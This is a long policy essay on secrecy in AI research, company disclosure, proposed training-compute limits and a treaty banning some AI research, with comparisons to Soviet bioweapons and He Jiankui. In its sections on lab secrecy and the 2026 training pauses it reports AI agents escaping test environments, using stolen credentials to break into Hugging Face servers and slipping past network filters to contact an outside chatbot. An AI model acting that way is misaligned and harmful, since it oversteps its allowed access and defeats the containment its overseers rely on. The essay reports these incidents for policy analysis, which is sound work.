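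OpenAI's charter predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

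Copyright law may give companies another reason to keep quiet about training data. A company that lists the books it used makes it easier for their authors to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such copyright case for $1.5 billion. This secrecy would be an effect of regulation, even though copyright law does not require it.

Google DeepMind restricted publication mostly for competitive reasons. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to stop competitors from using its research. Staff also found it harder to publish papers that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed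 to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

Six months is about twice the longest publication delay that most leading universities let a sponsor impose. Another group could publish the same idea in that time, so DeepMind's researchers now run a risk that Szilard's 1939 plan for journals was supposed to remove. A company could reduce this risk by depositing dated manuscripts with a journal, but it would gain little unless its researchers threatened to leave.

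Some researchers did leave DeepMind, though perhaps not because of its stricter publication rules. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and senior engineers for each one it lost, according to the data company Zeki. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that the change coincided with the stricter rules. But 60% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish probably wouldn't have chosen Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither discloses how it trains its leading models. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left because of low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

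### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026 some companies were withholding entire models as well as the methods behind them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's routine risk report of August 2026 described an internal model, Model 2, that was stronger than Claude Mythos 5, the best model the company then offered the public. The risk report disclosed Model 2's existence even though the model itself remained private.

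Employees worried about some of these systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. If the employees are right, safety is a good reason not to release the models. But the companies can still use them, and a model that helps its developer build the next one affects the pace of progress even if it is never released.

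A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover models used only inside the company. Demis Hassabis proposed that companies show their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The forum post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Eli Tyre, who asked whether the proposal covered a company that never released its model and used it only to develop more powerful AI. A pause that banned releases but not internal use would have the same gap, and it might encourage companies to keep more of their models internal.

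### The dismissals at OpenAI

When companies publish little, outsiders depend heavily on what employees are free to tell them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was partly about what employees could say. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

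On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

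Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

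Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since a company has to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. On either account, its employees now know that a mistake or disagreement over what to tell an outside evaluator can get them fired. If they become more cautious, outsiders will learn less about OpenAI's research, even though no government has restricted it.

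### How academics in AI build a career

University researchers in AI still depend on publishing. In most sciences, journals matter most, but hiring committees in computer science also give great weight to papers at selective conferences. The largest, NeurIPS, attracted about 26,000 people in 2025. Many researchers post their papers in free online repositories before referees have read them. In 2024 these repositories carried about 62,500 AI papers, slightly more than conferences published.

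A paper posted in this way, called a preprint, establishes who had an idea first but also reveals it to everyone immediately. Under a review system like the NSA's, AI authors would have to wait for the reviewer before posting, because a reviewer cannot usefully object once thousands of people have downloaded the paper. Even a quick review would therefore slow down AI academics, who rely on speed to be first.

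AI researchers may accept some review. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, most of the 524 machine learning researchers who responded thought their institutions should check research for possible harm before publication. But the survey took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and a check by a researcher's own institution is much milder than a government's power to forbid a paper.

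Academics also need companies for access to the best models. In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an online interface, which lets researchers send questions and study the answers but usually does not let them examine the model's weights or see how the company trained it. A company can also withdraw an old model, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that used it. Academics can do more with models they can download, but the leading American companies do not offer their best models for download.

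Some researchers work for both a university and a company. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for ten years, and Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University while he led AI research at Facebook. Joint positions give professors, and sometimes their students, access to better equipment, but the company decides what they may publish about its work. If a government restricted university research but let companies continue, a professor with both jobs could spend more time at the company. Few of the virologists or stem cell researchers could have moved into company research so easily.

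Even people who study AI companies commonly move between academia and industry. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. He and his colleagues had finalized the scores before he started, and he stopped working on the project.

### What would have happened without a pause

Stanford HAI reports that about 63% of the people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to companies and 32% to universities. If the share joining companies were still 63% in the year after a pause began, the pause would not have pushed more graduates into companies.

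Universities have recently been catching up. Between 2022 and 2024, their hiring of new PhDs rose from 79 to 145, while companies' hiring rose only from 280 to 288. Some of the university jobs are probably temporary research posts, and people in them may later move to companies. But company hiring nearly stopped growing even without a pause, so a forecast of continued growth would have been wrong.

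Among people already at work, numbers have grown faster at companies. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled every year, and Anthropic's has grown faster still. Zeki counts 20,900 researchers and senior engineers at ten large AI companies worldwide. The United States and Canada have about 6,700 university staff in computing, many of whom do not study AI. The two counts cover different places and leave out students, but they suggest that private research already employs more people than open research.

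The net flow of AI researchers into the United States was also shrinking. Zeki's figures, which leave out China, show a net gain of about 325 leading AI authors and inventors in 2022, at the peak of a rolling average. By 2025 the gain had fallen to 26. If researchers began to leave after an American pause, opponents could easily blame the pause for a decline that had started years earlier. As with the scientists of Chinese descent who left after 2018, the useful measure would be how much the trend changed afterward.

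### How a pause could change what is visible

Restricting research that was already unpublished does not reduce what gets published, but it can move the work from a known company to an undeclared project. A restriction can also silence academics who were still publishing. Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking for better ways to train AI models. Of these, 800 work for companies and publish nothing, and 200 work at universities and publish everything. A government then bans all such research, and 80 of the company researchers and 10 of the academics continue in secret.

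| What the researchers do | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Publish openly at universities | 200 | 0 |
| Do private research at known companies | 800 | 0 |
| Do hidden research | 0 | 90 |
| Stop or change topic | 0 | 910 |

Opponents could truthfully say that all the remaining research is secret, whereas a fifth of the researchers used to publish. Supporters could reply that the number of people doing unpublished research has fallen from 800 to 90. The real loss of visibility is that the government now has to find the 80 company researchers, whom it could previously have visited at a known address, and that it no longer has the 200 academics' papers, which showed everyone, including regulators, roughly how quickly methods were improving.

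Academics would probably be the easiest to stop, because secret research would do little for their careers. Company researchers would give up less by continuing in secret, because their pay and shares do not depend on publication. A research-level pause could therefore stop the researchers whose work was easiest to monitor while having less effect on those in companies, unless the government could also check what companies were doing.

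A pause that required companies to report their work could instead make research more visible to the government, as the 2002 registration law did for American pathogen laboratories. If AI companies had to report large training runs, internal models and the research they were doing with them, the government would know about the work of the 800 private researchers in the example, even though they still published nothing.

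Some reporting of this kind already exists. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its report without any pause in place. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others. The difference was mostly in what they disclosed about the use of their models, not about training, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

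The public might see little of what companies report. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure. That may be enough to enforce a pause, since inspectors need the information more than the public does. But academics and journalists could not check whether the government was using the information well, and other countries would have to trust the government's assurance that the companies had stopped.

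## Limits on large training runs and the move to small experiments

Even a government that knew about every large training run would have to decide what to forbid. A limit on the size of training runs is the simplest rule, but developers could still improve their models by finding better methods and data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, puts growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. It cites a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. If that factor is three, a leading developer gains 15-fold a year in total (5 × 3), and a rule that froze the size of training runs would leave only the threefold gain from better methods. Because these gains compound, their relative pace is the ratio of their logarithms,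 and log 3 / log 15 is about 0.4. The freeze would therefore leave about 40% of the old pace even if nobody changed what they worked on.

Many people would change what they worked on if large training runs were limited. A company that owns enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but may not exceed 10²⁴, can use the same chips for 10,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP each. Its engineers no longer have a giant run to prepare, and they can beat their competitors only by getting more out of each permitted run. Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computing power will not by itself pause AI development, even if the limit is lower than what developers commonly use. Finke adds that developers who expect a limit to expire on a fixed date could use the time until then to prepare for a bigger effort.

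### A treaty that also restricts research

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI, the institute that stopped publishing by default in 2018, have written a detailed plan for closing this gap. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt it proposes could last decades.

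The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones freely. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are low. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing power as the treaty would allow, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. The 2024 AI21 Labs model, which took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been legal with approval.

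The research ban in Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training a model across many small, scattered clusters, and the design of better AI chips. Officials would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. Member countries would have to prevent anyone from doing the prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it themselves. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

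### The case for the ban, and the objections

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for restricting AI research. The first is that training methods keep improving. If methods improve threefold a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four years will match a run 81 times larger today (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). That is four times the size of GPT-4's training run, which used older methods.

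The lower threshold would become less effective too. Methods would improve 100-fold in about 4.2 years, and anyone could then, without permission, train a model as good as the treaty's upper limit allows today. Governments could keep lowering both thresholds, but after four years the upper one would have to fall to roughly where the lower one started, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

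The rate is very uncertain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, a threefold annual rate compounds to an 81-fold gain, a sixfold rate to about 1,300-fold, and a 60-fold rate to about 13 million-fold. The estimates vary so much partly because researchers compare new methods with different old ones, and partly because some count better training data as a method.

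Their other two reasons concern unexpected advances. First, another idea like the transformer could appear with little warning. That design alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Second, somebody might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less computing power, so its training would fall below any threshold.

The ban's boundary would be hard to draw. The 2025 draft restricts only research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or undermine verification, and officials would often have to guess whether a paper does that. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a broader version of Article VIII. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, as well as any change to how frontier models are created that makes AI more efficient to develop or use. The broader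 version is easier to apply, but it would cover a training method that only made a chatbot cheaper to run.

Critics also worry about what governments would do with the power to track researchers and inspect their work. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse this power, but argue that the risk of abuse, too, is greater under unrestricted development, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have no effective rivals. Belrose, who feared tyranny under a global pause, evidently weighed the two risks differently.

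In the United States, the publication ban would face the constitutional obstacle that Mark and Scher described, and every member would need a way to check that the others were complying. Peter Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* that researchers might move to countries that refuse such checks. He also expects a ban on human researchers to achieve far less once AI systems can do the research. Even so, he thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

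Some people outside MIRI also favor this approach. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal such as this treaty. If the talks failed, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

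### How much a ban would slow progress

The only estimate of compliance comes from a supporter of restrictions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that if countries made this research a crime, total effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because people would fear prosecution and disapproval and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the rules.

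Even an accurate figure for effort would not be enough to predict how fast methods would improve. If progress is proportional to effort, the 81-fold gain would take 40 years instead of four with a tenth of the effort. But researchers often duplicate each other's work and usually try the most promising ideas first, so cutting effort by nine tenths may slow progress by much less than that. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of effort, the same gain would take about 13 years (4 / √0.1). Nobody has established which formula is closer to the truth, so the table is only an illustration.

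| Effort left | Years to an 81-fold gain, if progress is proportional to effort | Years, if it goes with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 40 | 13 |
| 1% | 400 | 40 |

The 40% row comes from stem cell research. In the ten countries with restrictive rules, scientists' share of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells was about 40% of their share in similar fields. That is several times more than Scher's guess for AI. The comparison is rough, because some of those countries allowed part of the research, and an international ban with prison sentences would probably deter more people. But it is a reason to doubt that a treaty alone would reduce effort to below 10%.

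Average rates of progress also don't account for the danger of a sudden discovery. At a tenth of the old pace, methods improve by about 12% a year, so one secret discovery as important as the transformer would equal about 18 years of progress.

### Small experiments that change large models

A training limit would slow the search for better methods only if researchers needed large runs to find them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this for 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, two leading open models of 2024. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

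About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 chips, half the number that the draft treaty lets anyone own without monitoring. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the treaty's lower threshold, and ran on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of those still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of sharing a model's memory among many chips, was developed on the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a limit on cluster size would have blocked it even though a limit on FLOP would not.

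Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically. This supports his institute's case for a research ban, so the weaknesses of the data matter. He counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, and researchers may have run many failed ones first. He left out later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private. The FLOP used per experiment has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median experiment would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the treaty's limits would restrict many more of them. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to waste less computing power.

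Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about limits. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more computation it then needed. At that scale, the improvements they tested together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. With other improvements from the literature included, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

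They then looked for the missing gains in larger models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend, they estimated that it would need about 350 times as much at the scale of a typical large training run of 2023. The switch to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data, accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain (on a logarithmic scale).

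If most gains appear only in large models, a training limit prevents developers from benefiting fully from methods that work best above the limit. Developers may also fail to notice such a method, since it looks unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on computing power could slow the improvement of methods substantially. But none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 is a long extrapolation. They also did not study the recent methods for training models to reason.

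The two results are compatible because one concerns how much compute it takes to come up with an idea, and the other how much it takes to learn the idea's value. For example, the transformer's inventors needed one machine, and their design clearly beat the older one even in small tests, but most of its value appeared later in models thousands of times larger. A training limit in 2017 would not have prevented the invention, but it could have delayed the discovery of its importance.

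The level of the limit also matters. The training run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 350 used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the treaty's lower threshold. Developers working at the upper threshold would keep all the benefits of the transformer. They would miss only methods whose benefits appear above 10²⁴ FLOP. Those methods could accumulate untested until the limit ended, which would add to the jump in capability that Belrose expected after a pause.

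A small group could also do a lot without permission. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their full speed perform 10²² operations in about 18 days. A university laboratory with a permitted cluster could therefore finish an unmonitored run of the largest legal size every three weeks.

### What Chinese laboratories did with fewer chips

No country has yet limited the size of training runs. American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, but they have not forbidden anyone to do research. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, and a year later the government barred that too.

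DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and much of its research dealt with the chips' shortcomings. Its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips to make up for the slow connections. They did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which takes less time and memory. They also used a design that uses only about 5% of the model's parameters on any one piece of text. DeepSeek might have done some of this anyway, since more efficient training is useful with any number of chips, but the export controls made it urgent.

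Barnett expected the controls to have little effect on how fast China's methods improved, since its laboratories already had enough chips for experiments. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations he listed for its V3 model. That count probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. Finke's estimate that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones is consistent with Barnett's view. But nobody knows how small the gap would be without the controls, and Chinese companies have also obtained smuggled chips and rented others abroad.

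DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so Barnett could include V3 in his study. Alibaba and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, also released models for download with technical papers. American companies were disclosing less in the same years. DeepSeek and Alibaba still received low transparency scores, but a researcher could learn more about training a good model cheaply from a Chinese paper than from OpenAI.

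Part of the explanation is that researchers want credit for their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing, because competitors would catch up anyway, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. A company that lets its staff publish can therefore recruit people who might otherwise go to a richer competitor, much as Stern found that biologists would accept lower pay if they could publish. Scher and colleagues counted 199 names on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 177 on one from Alibaba and 168 on one from Moonshot. OpenAI and Google have also listed hundreds of contributors, but being named on a report that leaves out the methods does little for a researcher's scientific reputation.

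Their commercial position probably mattered too. A company with few chips cannot serve the whole world itself, so it loses less by letting others run its model. A challenger also gains more from publicity and has fewer secrets that the leaders do not already know. These incentives do not come from the export controls alone, and DeepSeek might have published as much with unlimited chips. Still, the case shows that a shortage of computing power need not push research into hiding, as long as the research remains legal and the researchers can take credit for it.

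### The training delays of 2026

American companies have also paused their own training. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the company paused again in September because its improved security was still inadequate.

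北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on OpenAI's statement of 25 September, reports that an AI agent had found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the network. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, testing them and running them with tools, but customers could still use ChatGPT. It said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one, and that it might pause again. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training.

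Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had led to the decision. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

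The researchers mostly seem to have changed topic without changing employer. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to projects such as alignment. Earlier, after its models broke out of test environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, according to 北京商报. OpenAI used some of its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the new containment. Smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

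None of these statements mentions anyone resigning to keep training models, though a company would have little reason to mention it. The researchers also had little reason to resign, since they kept their pay and shares and expected to return to their old work within weeks. Much of the new work was a condition for starting the next model, so it was closer to preparation than to a change of field. The episodes show that a company can reassign its frontier researchers quickly when it chooses to, but they are poor evidence about a long halt imposed by a government. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

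### Which papers would still earn credit

University researchers rarely train large models, so a limit at 10²⁴ FLOP would affect them much less than companies and forbid almost nothing they do. The limit would make their papers on efficient training more valuable. A method that halves the computation is useful today, but a company can often buy more chips instead. If nobody could train a larger model, every developer would need such methods, and a university group with eight chips could find some of them.

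Academics would therefore have more reason to work on efficiency. They would also face more rivals, as researchers did in the most promising projects that Hill and Stein studied. If the rules limited only training, the pursuit of credit would push academics towards the research that weakens the limit fastest, and anyone planning an illegal run could read the results. Regulators could read them too, so they would at least know how quickly their threshold was becoming obsolete.

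Companies might publish less if they all had to stay below the same limit, because better methods would then be their main advantage over each other. The Chinese laboratories published under a hardware limit, but they were trying to catch up, and a company in the lead would have more to lose by publishing.

A research ban would reverse the incentive for academics. The table uses the 2025 draft of the treaty to compare how the two rules would treat several kinds of paper.

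| Kind of paper | Under a training limit alone | With the research ban as well |
|---|---|---|
| A much cheaper way to train general-purpose models | Legal, and worth more than before | Restricted, and probably prohibited |
| Training one model across many small clusters | Legal, and worth more than before | Restricted, and probably prohibited |
| A new kind of AI that needs few chips | Legal | Restricted if it could lead to superintelligence |
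| A model for reading medical scans | Legal | Legal and encouraged |
| A study of how an existing model behaves | Legal | Legal, unless it also points to better training methods |

A professor could not get a grant for prohibited work, supervise a student on it or publish it in a member country. An academic who continued in secret would risk prison for a result that could not help them get a job. Most would probably turn to the last two kinds of paper, as most American stem cell researchers kept to the cell lines the government would fund.

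Research that fits more than one category would be hard to regulate. A better way to train a model on medical scans may also work on text, and its inventor would have good reason to describe it as medical research. Officials could later move the boundary between categories, and a doctoral student might be left with a half-finished thesis on a restricted topic, as happened to students during the American pause on gain-of-function research. Some academics would avoid the area, while others would work as close to the boundary as they could because papers there would attract the most attention.

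Some researchers would make a prohibited discovery by accident. The treaty would have each country set up a secure system for reporting such discoveries. If officials dated the reports and promised to publish them when the halt ended, researchers could still hope for credit, as the discoverers of plutonium did. But the plutonium researchers waited only five years, and a promise of credit after several decades would do little to help someone who needs a job next year.

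Researchers would want to move abroad only if the new country had enough colleagues to reward their work. If the United States imposed a ban and China did not, an American researcher who moved to China could keep publishing for a large audience, with good students and several leading companies nearby. If both countries imposed a ban, academics could still move to one of the few countries without one, but most of the field could no longer publish work that built on their results.

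## How productive hidden research is, and how it is found

A researcher who moves abroad to escape a ban can still publish, so outsiders can judge what the move achieved. Research hidden from the authorities leaves no published record. How much hidden research matters depends on how much the team gets done and how long it avoids detection.

### What isolation costs a team

Researchers who hide their work get no outside criticism, so their mistakes last longer. They cannot advertise for recruits or use what other hidden teams have found. For these reasons, some supporters of a pause would be glad to see AI research go underground.

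Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, and ten teams each have a 10% chance per month of finding the next step. If the teams share their results, the chance that at least one finds the next step is 65% a month (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so all ten steps take about 15 months. If each team keeps its results to itself, the average team needs 100 months, and the fastest typically needs about 60.

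A rich government could avoid most of this loss by hiring all ten teams and letting them share results inside one secret institute. It could also recruit and train its own staff. If the rest of the world had stopped doing the research, the institute would miss few outside results.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest known project of this kind. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, an agency that supposedly made civilian medicines. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at five main military research institutes and many other sites, and the work continued until the early 1990s.

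Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a country can gather the necessary information and experts and still fail if it doesn't organise and manage them well. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit, meaning that people often cannot put it into words and learn it by working beside someone who already has the skill.

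In Hear This Idea's 2024 interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave the example of Vector, a Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s. Its director was a famous smallpox expert and its staff were excellent virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an older Soviet facility. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

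Secrecy makes this learning harder. A covert programme divides its staff into groups that know little about each other, so a scientist who is stuck may never find out that a colleague elsewhere has solved the problem. Managers also prefer trusted people to experts. South Africa's covert programme put a dentist in charge of a facility, and Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones. In the Soviet Union, rival agencies competed for resources, long distances separated the sites, and some staff faked results.

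Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded in her 2014 book that secrecy "dramatically raises the financial cost of an illicit program" and also harms its science. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discussed this finding at length. In it, Alexander Montgomery credited Robert Oppenheimer with avoiding such problems in the Manhattan Project by minimizing bureaucracy and encouraging different groups to work together.

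The Soviet programme still produced a great deal, including hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, by a defector's account, and microbes that resisted many antibiotics. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the roundtable, asked how such a badly organised programme had accomplished anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have protected scientists from Moscow's interference. Iraq's programme was much smaller, and its scientists could not avoid interference from Saddam Hussein.

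The American programme suggests that secrecy is only part of why biological weapons are hard to make. The programme was legal until President Nixon ended it in 1969, so it did not have to hide its existence from treaty partners. It had excellent scientists, but in almost three decades it never produced a weapon that suited the military's needs.

A programme can also fall short of its goals and still be dangerous. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans thought the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city, although the programme was still years from a proper battlefield weapon. This supports Belrose's worry that research that survives a ban might be more dangerous per researcher. A hidden AI project could not easily ask outsiders to check its safety, and its managers would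 have a strong reason to conceal an accident.

Earlier examples assumed that displaced researchers were half as productive as before, but none of this evidence gives a figure for hidden researchers. The Soviet case suggests that secrecy lowers productivity, though nobody has measured by how much. Even if the loss is large, a government willing to employ 30,000 people can make up for it.

Hidden AI research would probably suffer less from the loss of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Belgian biologist who spent a year in New York learning to prepare a cell extract and then could not do it at home, perhaps because the water was different. Software behaves much more predictably when moved to another data centre. But running a huge training project takes judgement that few people have. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer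 than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A hidden project would struggle to recruit any of them unnoticed.

### How the Soviet programme came to light

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the American government suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed that it was ten times larger than they had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of the programme's most senior scientists, confirmed this after he defected to the United States in 1992.

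Tens of thousands of people therefore worked in the programme for about 15 years before an insider revealed its size. Many of them knew only their own part of it, and few could leave the country. The case shows that a large secret project need not leak soon, at least in a closed society.

### He Jiankui's wish for recognition

A much smaller secret came out because the scientist behind it wanted credit. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese rules forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and investigators later found that he had used a forged ethics approval. One of the women who received the embryos gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018.

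On 25 November, MIT Technology Review revealed the project after its reporter Antonio Regalado found documents that He's team had posted in a Chinese register of clinical trials earlier that month. Medical journals generally expect researchers to register their trials, and He was trying to publish a paper on the twins. He had also hired an American publicist, recorded videos for the public and let the Associated Press prepare a story. The AP published its story within hours of Regalado's report, and three days later He defended his work at a scientific meeting in Hong Kong. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and found that he had sought fame and profit.

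His wish for recognition exposed the experiment, but too late to stop it. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy months before the birth. Some objected privately, but none made the project public.

The case probably overstates how reliably ambition exposes hidden research, because people who don't want credit are less likely to be caught and become known. An AI researcher who published banned work would also be confessing to a crime. Some might still publish, as He did, but a person working for money or for a government would have no reason to.

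### Three kinds of violator

Scher divides the people who might break a ban on AI research into three groups, and the best way to find a violation differs for each.

| Possible violator | Main ways to find a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A government with a secret project | Whistleblowers, intelligence, inspections | It may have a data centre nobody knows about |
| A known AI company | Resident auditors, review of its code, interviews | Inspectors need access to trade secrets |
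| An academic or small group working alone | Tip-offs, interviews, reading publications | Some useful experiments need very little equipment |

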